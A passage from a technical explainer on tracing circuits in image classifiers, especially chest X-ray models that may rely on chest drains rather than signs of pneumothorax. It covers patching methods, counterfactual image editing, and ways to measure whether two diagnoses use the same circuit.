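share = (s(circuit only) − s(nothing)) / (s(whole network) − s(nothing))

"Nothing" means that all activations come from the reference, here the copy. The tube map's share is (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)), or one half.

Backup parts make a circuit harder to trace. If a network takes the larger of the two maps instead of adding them, patient A gets 3 − 1 = 2. Replacing either map alone still gives 2, so each appears to have no effect, but replacing both gives −1. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours depend on such redundant pathways, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variation, and recommend comparing every circuit with random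 sets of the same number of parts.

### Pruning a network down to a circuit

A ViT-Base has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Even if all the heads in a layer share one input, a simplification that Żukowska and colleagues use, it has roughly 2,000 connections, far too many to test every combination. Conmy and colleagues introduced an automatic method for language models in 2023, called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which tests the connections one at a time:

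1. Start at the output and work backwards.
2. Replace what one connection carries with the activations from the altered copy.
3. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection, which means that it carries the copy's activations from then on. Otherwise keep it, and go on to test the connections that feed into it.

ACDC has to run the network again for each connection, and the result depends on the threshold and the order of testing. In the network that takes the larger of two maps, if ACDC tests the tube map first, deleting it changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. ACDC then keeps the lung-edge map because it is the only one left. If ACDC tested the lung-edge map first, it would keep the tube map instead.

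Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the connections at once:

effect ≈ (∂s/∂h) × (h on the original − h on the copy)

Here h is what a connection carries, and ∂s/∂h is a rate of change like those in Grad-CAM. EAP needs one run on each image and one backward pass, which calculates all the rates at once.

The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same from the original to the copy. Suppose the signal from a drain adds 3h to the sum until h reaches 1, and any further rise in h adds nothing. If h is 2 in the original and 0 in the copy, the true effect is 3. But the rate at h = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

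A refinement called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients", calculates the rate at several blends of the copy and the original and averages the results. In this example the rate is 3 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives the correct effect of 3. EAP-IG is still an approximation and takes more passes than EAP, but it doesn't need a separate run for every connection.

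### Circuits for corgis and revolvers

Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to vision transformers and called the result Vi-CD. To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. In the altered copies, a program had replaced the object with a plausible background. Vi-CD deletes a connection if removing it changes the class's score by less than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance.

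On a ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits that had near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections (fewer than about 200). EAP-IG needed around ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than deleting connections at random. Vi-CD is slower than either because it has to test each connection at least once.

The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the class itself. It shows that the zebra circuit is sufficient for recognising zebras, but not that it wouldn't also classify a horse as a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence on this in a separate test. They merged the circuits for two classes, and the combined circuit could distinguish between the classes without further training.

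The comparison of two corgi breeds with a revolver used OpenCLIP, a CLIP model for photographs. The corgi circuits also shared more connections with each other than with the circuit for a tench (a fish), and the revolver's circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. So at least one photograph model reuses more of its connections for similar classes. The equivalent result for chest X-rays would be more overlap between the circuits for pneumothorax and effusion than between either of them and the circuit for cardiomegaly.

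However, the circuits for a single class also varied between runs. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. The Jaccard overlap between runs was only 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of 200 connections each, an overlap of 0.7 means they share about 165. Of the connections, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections from attention heads varied the most. The circuits were more consistent when the runs used more photographs.

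Żukowska and colleagues think that the model contains several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job. Whether or not they are right, an overlap of 0.7 between the circuits for two diseases wouldn't show that the model treats them differently, because the circuits from two runs on the same disease might also overlap by only 0.7.

### A circuit for one image

A circuit pooled from 128 images can't show whether the model used different routes for patients A and B. That requires a circuit for each image. According to Barez and colleagues, most of these methods were designed for whole tasks, although recent work has extended EAP-IG to single prompts in language models.

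Kim and colleagues' method finds a circuit for a single photograph in a few seconds. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer, so that the circuit would consist of features rather than whole attention heads. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer through the features in the next layer. On 1,500 photographs, the circuits accounted for an average of 94% of the output, compared with 61% for circuits made of the network's own units.

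One of their circuits, for a photograph of a freight car, included features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car, so it is a shortcut. Kim and colleagues disabled a feature like this for each of seven classes. The model got better at telling real examples from images that showed only the shortcut (average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

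*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also draws circuits for single photographs, but without patching. It scores each connection by multiplying its weight by the activation that feeds into it, and uses gradients as a second guide. This method is quick and works on convolutional networks, but a connection can score highly even if replacing what it carries would leave the model's answer unchanged.

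### The altered copy decides what patching can find

Vi-CD's copies keep the background, so if a model recognises freight cars partly by the rails beneath them, the rails are in both the original and the copy. A connection that carries only information about the rails has the same activations in both runs, so swapping them does nothing and Vi-CD deletes the connection. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object, but it would hide shortcuts from someone looking for them in a chest X-ray model.

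Suppose we make a copy of A's X-ray with the pneumothorax removed but the drain left in. Vi-CD's rule would delete the tube map from the circuit, but the deleted map would still carry the activations from the copy, which shows the drain. The remaining circuit's sum would therefore be 3 from the original's lung edge, plus 3 from the copy's drain, minus 1. The total is 5, the same as for the whole network. The circuit would pass the faithfulness test while containing only the lung edge, even though half of the evidence came from the drain.

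The same method can find a shortcut if it is given different copies. Written words easily mislead OpenCLIP, which often labels a photograph "orange" if that word is written on it, whatever the photograph shows. Żukowska and colleagues used photographs with words as the originals and the same photographs without words as the copies. Vi-CD found the connections that carried the text's influence.

One test of these circuits was to weaken the text's influence along their connections. With large text, the share of photographs for which the model gave the written word as its answer fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on photographs without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text along the border, which is more like the labels on an X-ray, the share fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but accuracy on photographs without text fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Weakening random connections worked much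 less well.

Kim and colleagues don't need a copy because they use each feature's median activation across the dataset as the reference. This method can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, as with the graffiti. But it also picks up everything else unusual about the image, so it can't isolate the effect of one change.

### Two edits for patient A

To separate the lung from the drain, an audit needs one copy of A's X-ray without the pneumothorax and another without the drain. A third copy without either is useful as a check. These are the sums they would get in the invented network:

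| Version of A's X-ray | Pneumothorax | Drain | Sum | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | present | 5 | |
| Healed lung | removed | present | 2 | parts that carry evidence from the lung |
| No drain | present | removed | 2 | parts that carry evidence from the drain |
| Neither | removed | removed | −1 | parts that carry evidence from either |

The healed-lung copy resembles patient C, and the no-drain copy resembles patient B. Comparing the sums suggests whether the model relied more on the lung or the drain, as in the earlier test of written explanations. Patching then shows which parts of the network carried that evidence.

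The copy with neither the lung edge nor the drain helps detect backup parts. If a network takes the larger of the two maps, removing only the lung edge or only the drain changes nothing. An auditor who made only those two copies might conclude that the model used something else. A network can also respond only when it finds both features. Either edit would then remove the whole response, so the two effects would add up to more than the total.

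The same edits work for the other patients. Removing B's pneumothorax gives a lung circuit from an image that never had a drain, which we can compare with A's lung circuit. Removing C's drain gives a drain circuit to compare with A's. An auditor could also add something to an image, as Cooke and colleagues did with *RoentMod*.

The editor needs to know where the pneumothorax and the drain are, which limits the choice of X-rays. Kina and Petersen used CheXpert, which has no drain labels, and SIIM-ACR, which has outlines of each pneumothorax. SIIM-ACR's drain labels only record whether there is a drain, and some images have no drain label. CANDID-PTX has outlines of both.

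### Removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made copies of X-rays from CANDID-PTX with the lung edited to look healed. Their editor is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step, guided by text. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an X-ray, RadEdit adds noise and then removes it while following a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest.

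An image-editing model can learn the same association between drains and pneumothorax as the classifiers, so when it removes one, it tends to remove the other. Pérez-García and colleagues found that LANCE, an earlier method that relies only on the prompt, could erase the drain along with the pneumothorax.

RadEdit prevents this with two outlines. The prompt applies only inside an "edit" outline around the pneumothorax. After each step, RadEdit restores the original content inside a "keep" outline around the drain. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. The method assumes that the two outlines mostly don't overlap. Where a drain runs through the pneumothorax, the strip around the drain must stay unchanged.

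Only about 1% of the images in CANDID-PTX show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set had 16 of them. RadEdit produced 628 more by editing out the pneumothorax. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it still reported a pneumothorax in about four in five edited images.

The classifier might have failed because the edits were poor. To check, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, trained on SIIM-ACR to detect pneumothorax and to outline both pneumothoraces and drains. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones. If the edits had left most of the pneumothoraces in place, this classifier should have failed too. The researchers believe the 12-point gap comes from the second classifier still relying on drains, though less than the first, but it could also come from some edits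 that didn't work.

The same pattern appeared with COVID-19. A classifier trained on positive and negative images from different sources dropped from a score of 99.1% to 5.5% when RadEdit removed the signs of disease but left the side markers. A classifier trained on images from a single source scored 74.4% before the edit and 76.0% after.

These experiments measured only the classifiers' outputs. Patching activations between the same pairs of images could show which connections carry the evidence from the lung.

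A newer editor makes fewer mistakes than RadEdit. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, compared their program with RadEdit on 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding in MIMIC X-rays. They counted an edit as valid if it made the requested change, left other findings and devices alone, and looked realistic. Their editor produced valid edits 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for RadEdit, and made unintended changes in 0.8% of cases, compared with 7.0%. Two readers reviewed 240 of the requests without knowing which program had made each image, and their results were similar.

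Of the new editor's 182 pneumothorax removals, 170 were valid. Across all the findings, it preserved the devices in 476 of the 480 images that had them. This makes it a good candidate for producing healed-lung copies, although all the test images came from one hospital's data.

### Removing the drain and keeping the pneumothorax

Afaq and Raza tested edits to six findings, none of them devices. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited devices in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, using the BRAX dataset, which has a label for them. Their editor, RadCF, doesn't need outlines. A separate classifier's output matched the requested device change in 73% of cases.

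That leaves more than a quarter of the edits in doubt, although the classifier may be wrong about some of them. The label also covers other support devices, so the figure for chest drains alone could be higher or lower. On this evidence, editors remove drains less reliably than they remove pneumothoraces.

### How a faulty edit misleads

If an edit changes too much, patching can make a shortcut look like evidence of disease. Suppose that healing A's lung also makes the drain fainter, so that the tube map falls from 3 to 1. Swapping the tube map then has an effect of 2, and the map is wrongly included in the lung circuit. If an edit changes too little, for example by leaving part of the lung edge, the lung-edge map barely changes, and the model seems to rely on the lung less than it does.

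An editor can also leave traces of its own, such as smoother texture, and patching would then find the parts of the model that respond to those traces. Xing and colleagues checked for this by asking an editor to change nothing. When they adapted an editor trained on CheXpert to NIH images without retraining the part that encodes and redraws the picture, it distorted the area around the lungs even in this test. Retraining that part removed most of the distortion. An auditor could reduce the problem by running the original through the editor with no change requested and using the result in place of the original for patching. Both images would then share many of the same traces.

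In another experiment, Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which projection predicted effusion to different degrees, then edited images to switch the projection. The edits changed 47% of predictions when the correlation in the training data was strongest and 11% when there was none. The ordinary AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so the edits revealed a shortcut that the usual test missed. But small effects are weak evidence of a shortcut, because some predictions changed even without the correlation.

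Automatically filtering out bad edits can also introduce bias. Pérez-García and colleagues discarded edits if the change in the image didn't match the change in the text, according to another model, BioViL-T. They point out that BioViL-T may be biased too. If it also associates drains with pneumothorax, the filter could reject good edits that remove the pneumothorax but leave the drain visible.

Faulty edits do more harm to a circuit for one patient than to one pooled across many patients. If 7% of edits contain an unintended change, about nine of 128 images are faulty, and their effects may largely average out unless the same mistake recurs. A circuit for patient A alone depends on a single pair of images, so someone would have to check the edited image by eye. It would also be safer to make several edits of the same X-ray and keep only the connections that appear every time.

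## Measuring whether two X-rays used the same circuit

Suppose an auditor has traced a circuit for each of patients A, B and C using the same method. Each time, the auditor compared the patient's X-ray with a copy that shows neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The three resulting lists of connections will differ at least a little. The auditor has to decide whether they differ enough to mean that the model flagged the patients for different reasons.

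### Overlap between two circuits

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the measure that Xiong and colleagues used for heatmaps. For circuits, it counts connections instead of areas:

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Identical circuits have an overlap of 1, and circuits with nothing in common have an overlap of 0.

In an invented example, the circuits for patients A, B and C each have ten connections. A's and C's circuits share eight connections, two of which are also in B's. B's other eight connections are in neither A's circuit nor C's.

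| Pair | Connections shared | Connections in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |

The model gave all three patients the same flag, but its circuit for A, who has a pneumothorax, overlapped far more with its circuit for C, who doesn't, than with its circuit for B, who does. A and C both have drains, which is the obvious explanation. But the shared connections could be responding to something else, such as both patients having been X-rayed in bed. The auditor would still have to edit the drains out of the images and check whether these connections stop contributing.

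Overlap figures can also be misleading. Two circuits of the same size have an overlap of only 0.33 if they share half their connections, and 0.5 if they share two thirds. The measure counts every connection equally, whether it adds 3 or 0.01 to the model's weighted sum.

### Averages can hide a second route

With hundreds of X-rays, researchers often want a single number for how consistent the circuits are. Li and Subramani use a measure called Reuse@P. They first build a common circuit from every part that appears in at least P% of the individual circuits. They then calculate how much of each individual circuit lies inside the common one, and take the average:

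Reuse@P = average over images of |common circuit ∩ image's circuit| / |image's circuit|

With three patients and P set to 50%, a connection has to appear in at least two circuits to be part of the common circuit. The common circuit is therefore the eight connections that A and C share. It contains eight of A's ten connections, eight of C's and two of B's, so the average reuse is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6.

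A and C have nearly the same circuit and B has a different one, but a reuse of 0.6 could be mistaken for a single circuit that varies somewhat from patient to patient. A and C also both have drains, though a researcher might well call the circuit they share "the pneumothorax circuit".

More data doesn't solve this problem. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients share a ten-connection circuit for drains, that the other 20, who have no drain, share a ten-connection circuit for the lung edge, and that the two circuits have two connections in common. The common circuit at P = 50% is then the drain circuit, and the average reuse is still 0.84, even though the untreated patients use only two of its ten connections.

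In this example, raising P above 80% shrinks the common circuit from ten connections to two and lowers reuse from 0.84 to 0.2. A sudden drop like this suggests that the images form groups. A more direct check is to calculate the overlap for every pair of patients and arrange the results in a grid. Here, the overlap would be 1 for every pair within a group and 0.11 for every mixed pair.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a real case of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject of a sentence. They took 1,000 examples written from several sentence templates, traced a circuit for each one, and compared every pair. The circuits formed two groups that corresponded to different templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also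 found that circuits depended on the template in a second model and for two other tasks.

The same grammatical rule fits all of these sentences, so a researcher would naturally have averaged them into one circuit. For X-rays, the equivalent of a template might be the projection, the scanner or the presence of a drain. An auditor can sort the grid by any of these that were recorded.

The auditor could also compare two circuits by running patient B's X-ray with only patient A's circuit active and checking whether the model still flags B. This is worth doing because a circuit can have the opposite effect on a different input. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another, and the model then favoured singular verbs.

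They also found a problem with measuring a circuit's faithfulness on a single example. The usual formula divides by the difference between the model's outputs for the original and the altered copy, so the result can be enormous when that difference is close to zero. For one sentence, the error (0 is perfect) was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. An X-ray whose score barely changes after editing could produce equally extreme values. In such cases, the gap between the circuit's score and the whole model's score, without dividing, is more informative.

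### How much overlap is a lot?

We can't interpret an overlap of 0.67 without knowing how much unrelated circuits overlap. Suppose the auditor adds patient D, whom the model flags for an enlarged heart and who has no drain or pacemaker. D's circuit also has ten connections, including the two that A, B and C all share, but none of their others. The overlap between A and D is then 0.11, the same as between A and B. So B's circuit is no more like A's than the circuit for an unrelated disease is. The two connections that all four circuits share may do something the model needs for any chest X-ray.

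If D had shared six connections with A, their overlap would have been 0.43. The 0.67 overlap between A and C would then be much weaker evidence that the model flagged A and C for the same reason.

Another baseline is the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits are each a random fraction q of the model's connections, their expected overlap is roughly q/(2 − q), which is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the connections and 0.18 for circuits with 30%. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so it is safest to compare circuits of the same size.

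Random circuits can be too weak a baseline, because some parts of a network score highly whatever the input. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used a stricter one. They trained language models to write the next step of short logic proofs, and compared an ordinary model with a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and type, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selections that favoured the high-scoring groups, so the two models' circuits overlapped hardly more than expected by chance.

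A high overlap can be equally uninformative. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, which would usually count as good agreement. But random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

How a program breaks ties can matter even more. Sheng and Fu also compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model and got an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had identical scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model's list, so both top tens tended to include the same heads from early in the list. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They were comparing two models, but the same mistake could make two X-rays appear to use the same circuit. Testing an unrelated disease such as cardiomegaly would help expose the mistake, because its circuit would also include heads from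 early in the list and match the pneumothorax circuit suspiciously well.

Wu and colleagues used a baseline like this when they tested whether models trained with most of their weights at zero use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates increased as more weights were set to zero. But the overlap between different tasks also increased, and for one of the tasks it reached a similar level, so the models might have just been using the same parts for more purposes.

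Two extractions of the same circuit won't match perfectly, as the repeated runs of Vi-CD showed. An auditor can estimate the highest overlap to expect by repeating the extraction on the same X-ray with a new edit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee stability, which could make this limit less of a problem.

### The specificity gap

Two circuits can share many connections that hardly affect the diagnosis, or only a few that matter a great deal. The specificity gap measures effects instead. Li and Subramani calculate it from the fall in a task's accuracy when they set a circuit's activations to zero:

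specificity gap = fall from disabling the task's own circuit − average fall from disabling the other tasks' circuits

Suppose disabling the pneumothorax circuit lowers a model's accuracy on pneumothorax by 30 percentage points, disabling the effusion circuit lowers it by 20, and disabling the cardiomegaly circuit lowers it by 4. The average drop for the other two circuits is 12 points, so the gap is 18 points. Reporting the gaps separately would be better for a question about similar diseases, since the gap is 10 points for effusion and 26 for cardiomegaly.

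A small gap can mean that two diseases depend on the same parts, or that neither circuit has much effect. To distinguish between these, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with random parts from the rest of the model, matched for number and type. In one task, the model had to work out whether expressions such as "true and (false or true)" are true. The same heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably across expressions, but disabling them did little more damage than disabling random ones.

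Accuracy is a poor measure for most chest diseases because they are rare in the test data. On the NIH images, a model that stopped flagging pneumothorax would still be correct about 95% of the time. The fall in AUROC, or in the share of cases the model catches, would be more informative.

### Whole parts, neurons or features

The size of a circuit's parts affects the results more than anything else in Li and Subramani's study. They traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each task, keeping the 10% of parts with the highest scores, and set P to 50%. They used two fast approximations, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP uses different rules from EAP-IG to pass credit backwards through the network.

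| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The small number of components partly explains the result for whole heads and blocks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 234 heads and blocks, so a circuit of the top 10% contains about 24. In the EAP-IG circuits, nearly all of these were MLP blocks, whatever the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits could hardly have differed much between examples or tasks.

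The same could happen with a vision transformer for X-rays. In a ViT-Base, a circuit of the top 10% would have about 16 parts. If every disease's circuit includes all 12 MLP blocks, any two circuits will share at least 12 parts and have an overlap of at least 0.6. An auditor might conclude that the model diagnoses pneumothorax and an enlarged heart in much the same way, even if the two circuits had none of their four attention heads in common.

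Li and Subramani examined the 17 parts that all six tasks shared in another model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads gave nearly eight times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the text itself, so it is unlikely to contain much information about any particular task.

Li and Subramani disabled only the parts unique to one task's circuit, and in most cases this hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%. So a head or block that appears in the circuit for pneumothorax but not in the one for effusion isn't necessarily a pneumothorax detector.

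With neurons, overlap followed task similarity much more closely. The circuits for easy and hard science questions had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model, and no other pair exceeded 0.19. The multiple-choice format can't explain this, because another task was also multiple choice. If neurons in a chest X-ray model behave the same way, the circuits for pneumothorax and effusion might overlap noticeably with each other but hardly at all with the circuit for cardiomegaly.

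The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The model may solve each example differently, which would make sense for science questions that depend on different facts. Alternatively, many neurons may do nearly the same job, and small differences between examples may decide which score highest. An auditor who compared X-rays neuron by neuron could therefore find a different circuit for every patient, even if the model had used the lung edge each time.

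Features from a sparse autoencoder might seem a good compromise, since each one is supposed to stand for something recognisable. Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma 2 2B:

| Parts in Gemma 2 2B (EAP-IG) | Average reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |

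The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, and most of the improvement came from addition. Their main advantage was that the common circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, so examining each part by hand is more practical. These results come from only one model, which was a language model rather than an X-ray model.

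One of the tasks also shows that the features that recur are not always the ones that determine the answer. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as Bilbo to Frodo, with the recipient's name. When Li and Subramani disabled the 256 features that recurred across the sentences, the model still got every answer right. But when they disabled each sentence's own highest-scoring features, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that choose the name vary from sentence to sentence.

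Circuits for X-rays could mislead in the same way. The features that recur across X-rays might represent an ordinary front view of the chest, while the features that detect a collapsed lung vary with the collapse's side and size. The shared circuit would then look consistent without explaining the diagnosis. Disabling it would reveal this, because the model would still flag the same patients.

The tracing method also affects which circuit is found. When circuits were made of whole heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Disabling the EAP-IG circuits lowered the models' accuracy more than disabling random parts did, by an extra 56% of the original accuracy. For the RelP circuits, the extra drop was 11%. An auditor who used one method for pneumothorax and the other for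 effusion would mostly be measuring the difference between the methods.

For chest X-rays, these results favour small parts over whole heads and blocks. Features look more practical than neurons because an auditor can combine the ones that respond to the same thing. For example, separate features for the edges of the left and right lungs would make X-rays of two patients with the same disease appear to use different circuits. Treating them as a single "lung edge" feature would fix this. But the auditor has to base the groups on tests with patients like B and C, because a group for "pale lines" would combine lung edges with drains and hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

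### Sorting diagnoses into strategies

All of these measures treat a part as either in a circuit or out of it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced a method that also takes into account how much each feature contributes. They call it prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX, and it works in four steps:

1. Choose one layer of a network and run all the training images of a class through it.
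2. For each image, calculate how much each feature in that layer contributed to the score for the class.
3. Sort the images into clusters with similar contributions. Each cluster represents a strategy, and its centre is called a prototype.
4. Compare the contributions for a new image with these prototypes.

In their experiments, each feature was a single unit of the layer. They calculated the contributions by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer. They then modelled the clusters as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

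p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here ν is the list of contributions for one image. N is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the prototype μ, and Σ describes the cluster's spread in each direction. Each λ is the share of images in a cluster. If ln p(ν) is unusually low, the image is an outlier. The difference ν − μ shows which features contributed more or less than usual.

In the invented network with a lung-edge map and a tube map, the contributions are (3, 3) for patient A, (3, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C. Suppose the pneumothorax training images form two clusters, centred on (3, 3) for patients with drains and (3, 0) for patients without. A and B each match a prototype exactly. C is closer to the first prototype but differs from it by (−3, 0) because the usual evidence from the lung is missing, which would be a good reason to doubt C's flag.

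Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on networks for ordinary photographs. In one test, they formed clusters from eight related kinds of animal and tried to match new images to the right one. Averaged over several layers, they matched 56% to 71% of the images correctly using the units' contributions and 25% to 42% using their activations, depending on the network. Guessing would give 12.5%. This supports comparing what the network used rather than everything it detected.

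PCX also uncovered several shortcuts and errors in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

- For the class "carton", the most important feature of the prototype was a Chinese watermark that covered the whole image.
- A group of outliers in the same class consisted of cartons with cats in them. The network was using features of the cats as evidence for a carton.
- A network labelled an unrelated, blurry photograph "Windsor tie". The closest prototype also depended heavily on blur, because many of the training photographs of ties had a low resolution.
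- Some prototypes came from mislabelled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

The outlier score measures how common a strategy is, which has little to do with whether it is medically sound. The watermark was part of the normal strategy for cartons, so looking only at outliers would have missed it. Drains could cause the same problem. If 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, the main prototype will include it, and patient B will look unusual. Even if B matches the smaller cluster's prototype perfectly, B's ln p will be lower than A's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, assuming the two clusters have the same shape and are well separated. With only one cluster, the prototype would be (3, 2.4), and B's flag would seem to lack evidence from a drain.

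The number of clusters therefore matters, and the researcher has to choose it. When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more clusters, the cats in cartons got their own prototype, but the prototypes also varied more when the researchers changed the training images. Estimates of a cluster's spread also become unreliable when it contains few images, so rare diseases would be especially difficult.

PCX examines a single layer, so it also can't trace a circuit or show whether two X-rays reached that layer by the same route. A, B and C could still get similar results if one unit responds to both lung edges and tubes. But PCX can sort thousands of X-rays quickly, so an auditor could use it to pick a few patients from each cluster, then use patching to trace the circuits the model used for their X-rays.

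### Direct evidence on chest diseases

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced circuits for several chest diseases and measured how much those circuits overlap. The idea that similar diagnoses share more of their circuits is based on studies of other kinds of model, such as the photograph model in which Żukowska and colleagues compared corgis with a revolver.

The closest work on medical images, *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), traces two kinds of mistake rather than two diseases, in vision-language models that answer questions about the images. In the first, the model follows a misleading sentence in the question even though it would otherwise have read the image correctly. In the second, it gives a definite answer after the researchers have masked the part of the image it needs.

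They looked for attention heads that they could disable to reduce one of the mistakes without affecting ordinary answers. In a model called Hulu-Med 4B, the heads behind the misleading-text mistake were in layers 12 to 22, and the heads behind the masked-image mistake were in layers 31 to 35, so the two sets had no heads in common. These are the effects of disabling six heads of each kind:

| Mistake and test set | Measure | Before | Six random heads disabled | Six chosen heads disabled |
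|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text before the question (VQA-RAD) | Followed the text | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Masked image (SLAKE) | Answered "unknown" | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |

These results show that small sets of parts can have large and distinct effects in a medical model, but not that its circuits are separate in general. Zhu and colleagues left out any head that the model also needed for ordinary answers, and two circuits would be most likely to share those heads. Tracing pneumothorax and effusion this way could miss a legitimate shared step, such as finding the border of the lung.

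The system that Tang and colleagues built could provide a rough comparison between diseases without further tracing. It diagnoses each of five findings, including effusion and cardiomegaly, from a weighted list of 20 to 50 patterns drawn from the same 5,000. Two random lists of 50 would share half a pattern on average, so even five shared patterns would be notable. Tang and colleagues don't report how many patterns the findings share. The comparison could make the findings look more different than they are, because the training method favours short lists. If two patterns carry nearly the same information, it may keep one for effusion and the other for cardiomegaly. The comparison would also leave out pneumothorax, which isn't one of the five findings.

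A direct study would need patients who have only one of the diseases, with and without drains. It would trace a circuit for each patient and compare the average overlap between groups. The results should depend on whether the model relies on the disease or the drain:

| Groups compared | Overlap if the model relies on the disease | Overlap if the model relies on drains |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain and pneumothorax without | High | Low |
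| Pneumothorax with a drain and effusion with a drain | Medium | High |
| Pneumothorax without a drain and effusion without | Medium | Hard to predict |
| Pneumothorax without a drain and cardiomegaly without devices | Low | Low |

"Medium" allows for a model reasonably using the lung border for both pneumothorax and effusion. The last connections in each circuit lead to different scores, so the researchers should leave them out when comparing diseases. They should also match patients by the size of the lung collapse, because patients who get drains may have larger collapses.

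The test set that Pedersen and colleagues used has enough images for the first comparison. The comparisons with effusion would take more work, because the drain labels are unreliable and someone would have to check them by eye.

The researchers would also have to account for pairs that share a patient. Twenty patients with drains and 20 without make 400 mixed pairs from only 40 patients, so one unusual X-ray affects 20 of those pairs. A simple solution is to shuffle the drain labels among the 40 patients many times and recalculate the overlaps each time. If the shuffled labels rarely produce a difference between matching and mixed pairs as large as the one found with the real labels, chance is an unlikely explanation.

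Finally, the study could disable the circuit traced from patients with drains and count how many pneumothoraces the model still detects in patients without drains. If it detects nearly as many as before, it has a separate circuit for those patients. If it misses most of them, the model uses some of the same parts for both groups, even if the two traced circuits overlap little.

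## When circuits differ because of the method

Two traced circuits can overlap very little even when the model did the same thing both times. Suppose a network has two maps that respond to the edge of a collapsed lung, and it uses whichever has the larger value. For patient B, who has a pneumothorax and no drain, the first map has a value of 3.3 and the second 3.0. For patient E, another untreated case, the values are 3.1 and 3.0. The network uses the first map for both patients.

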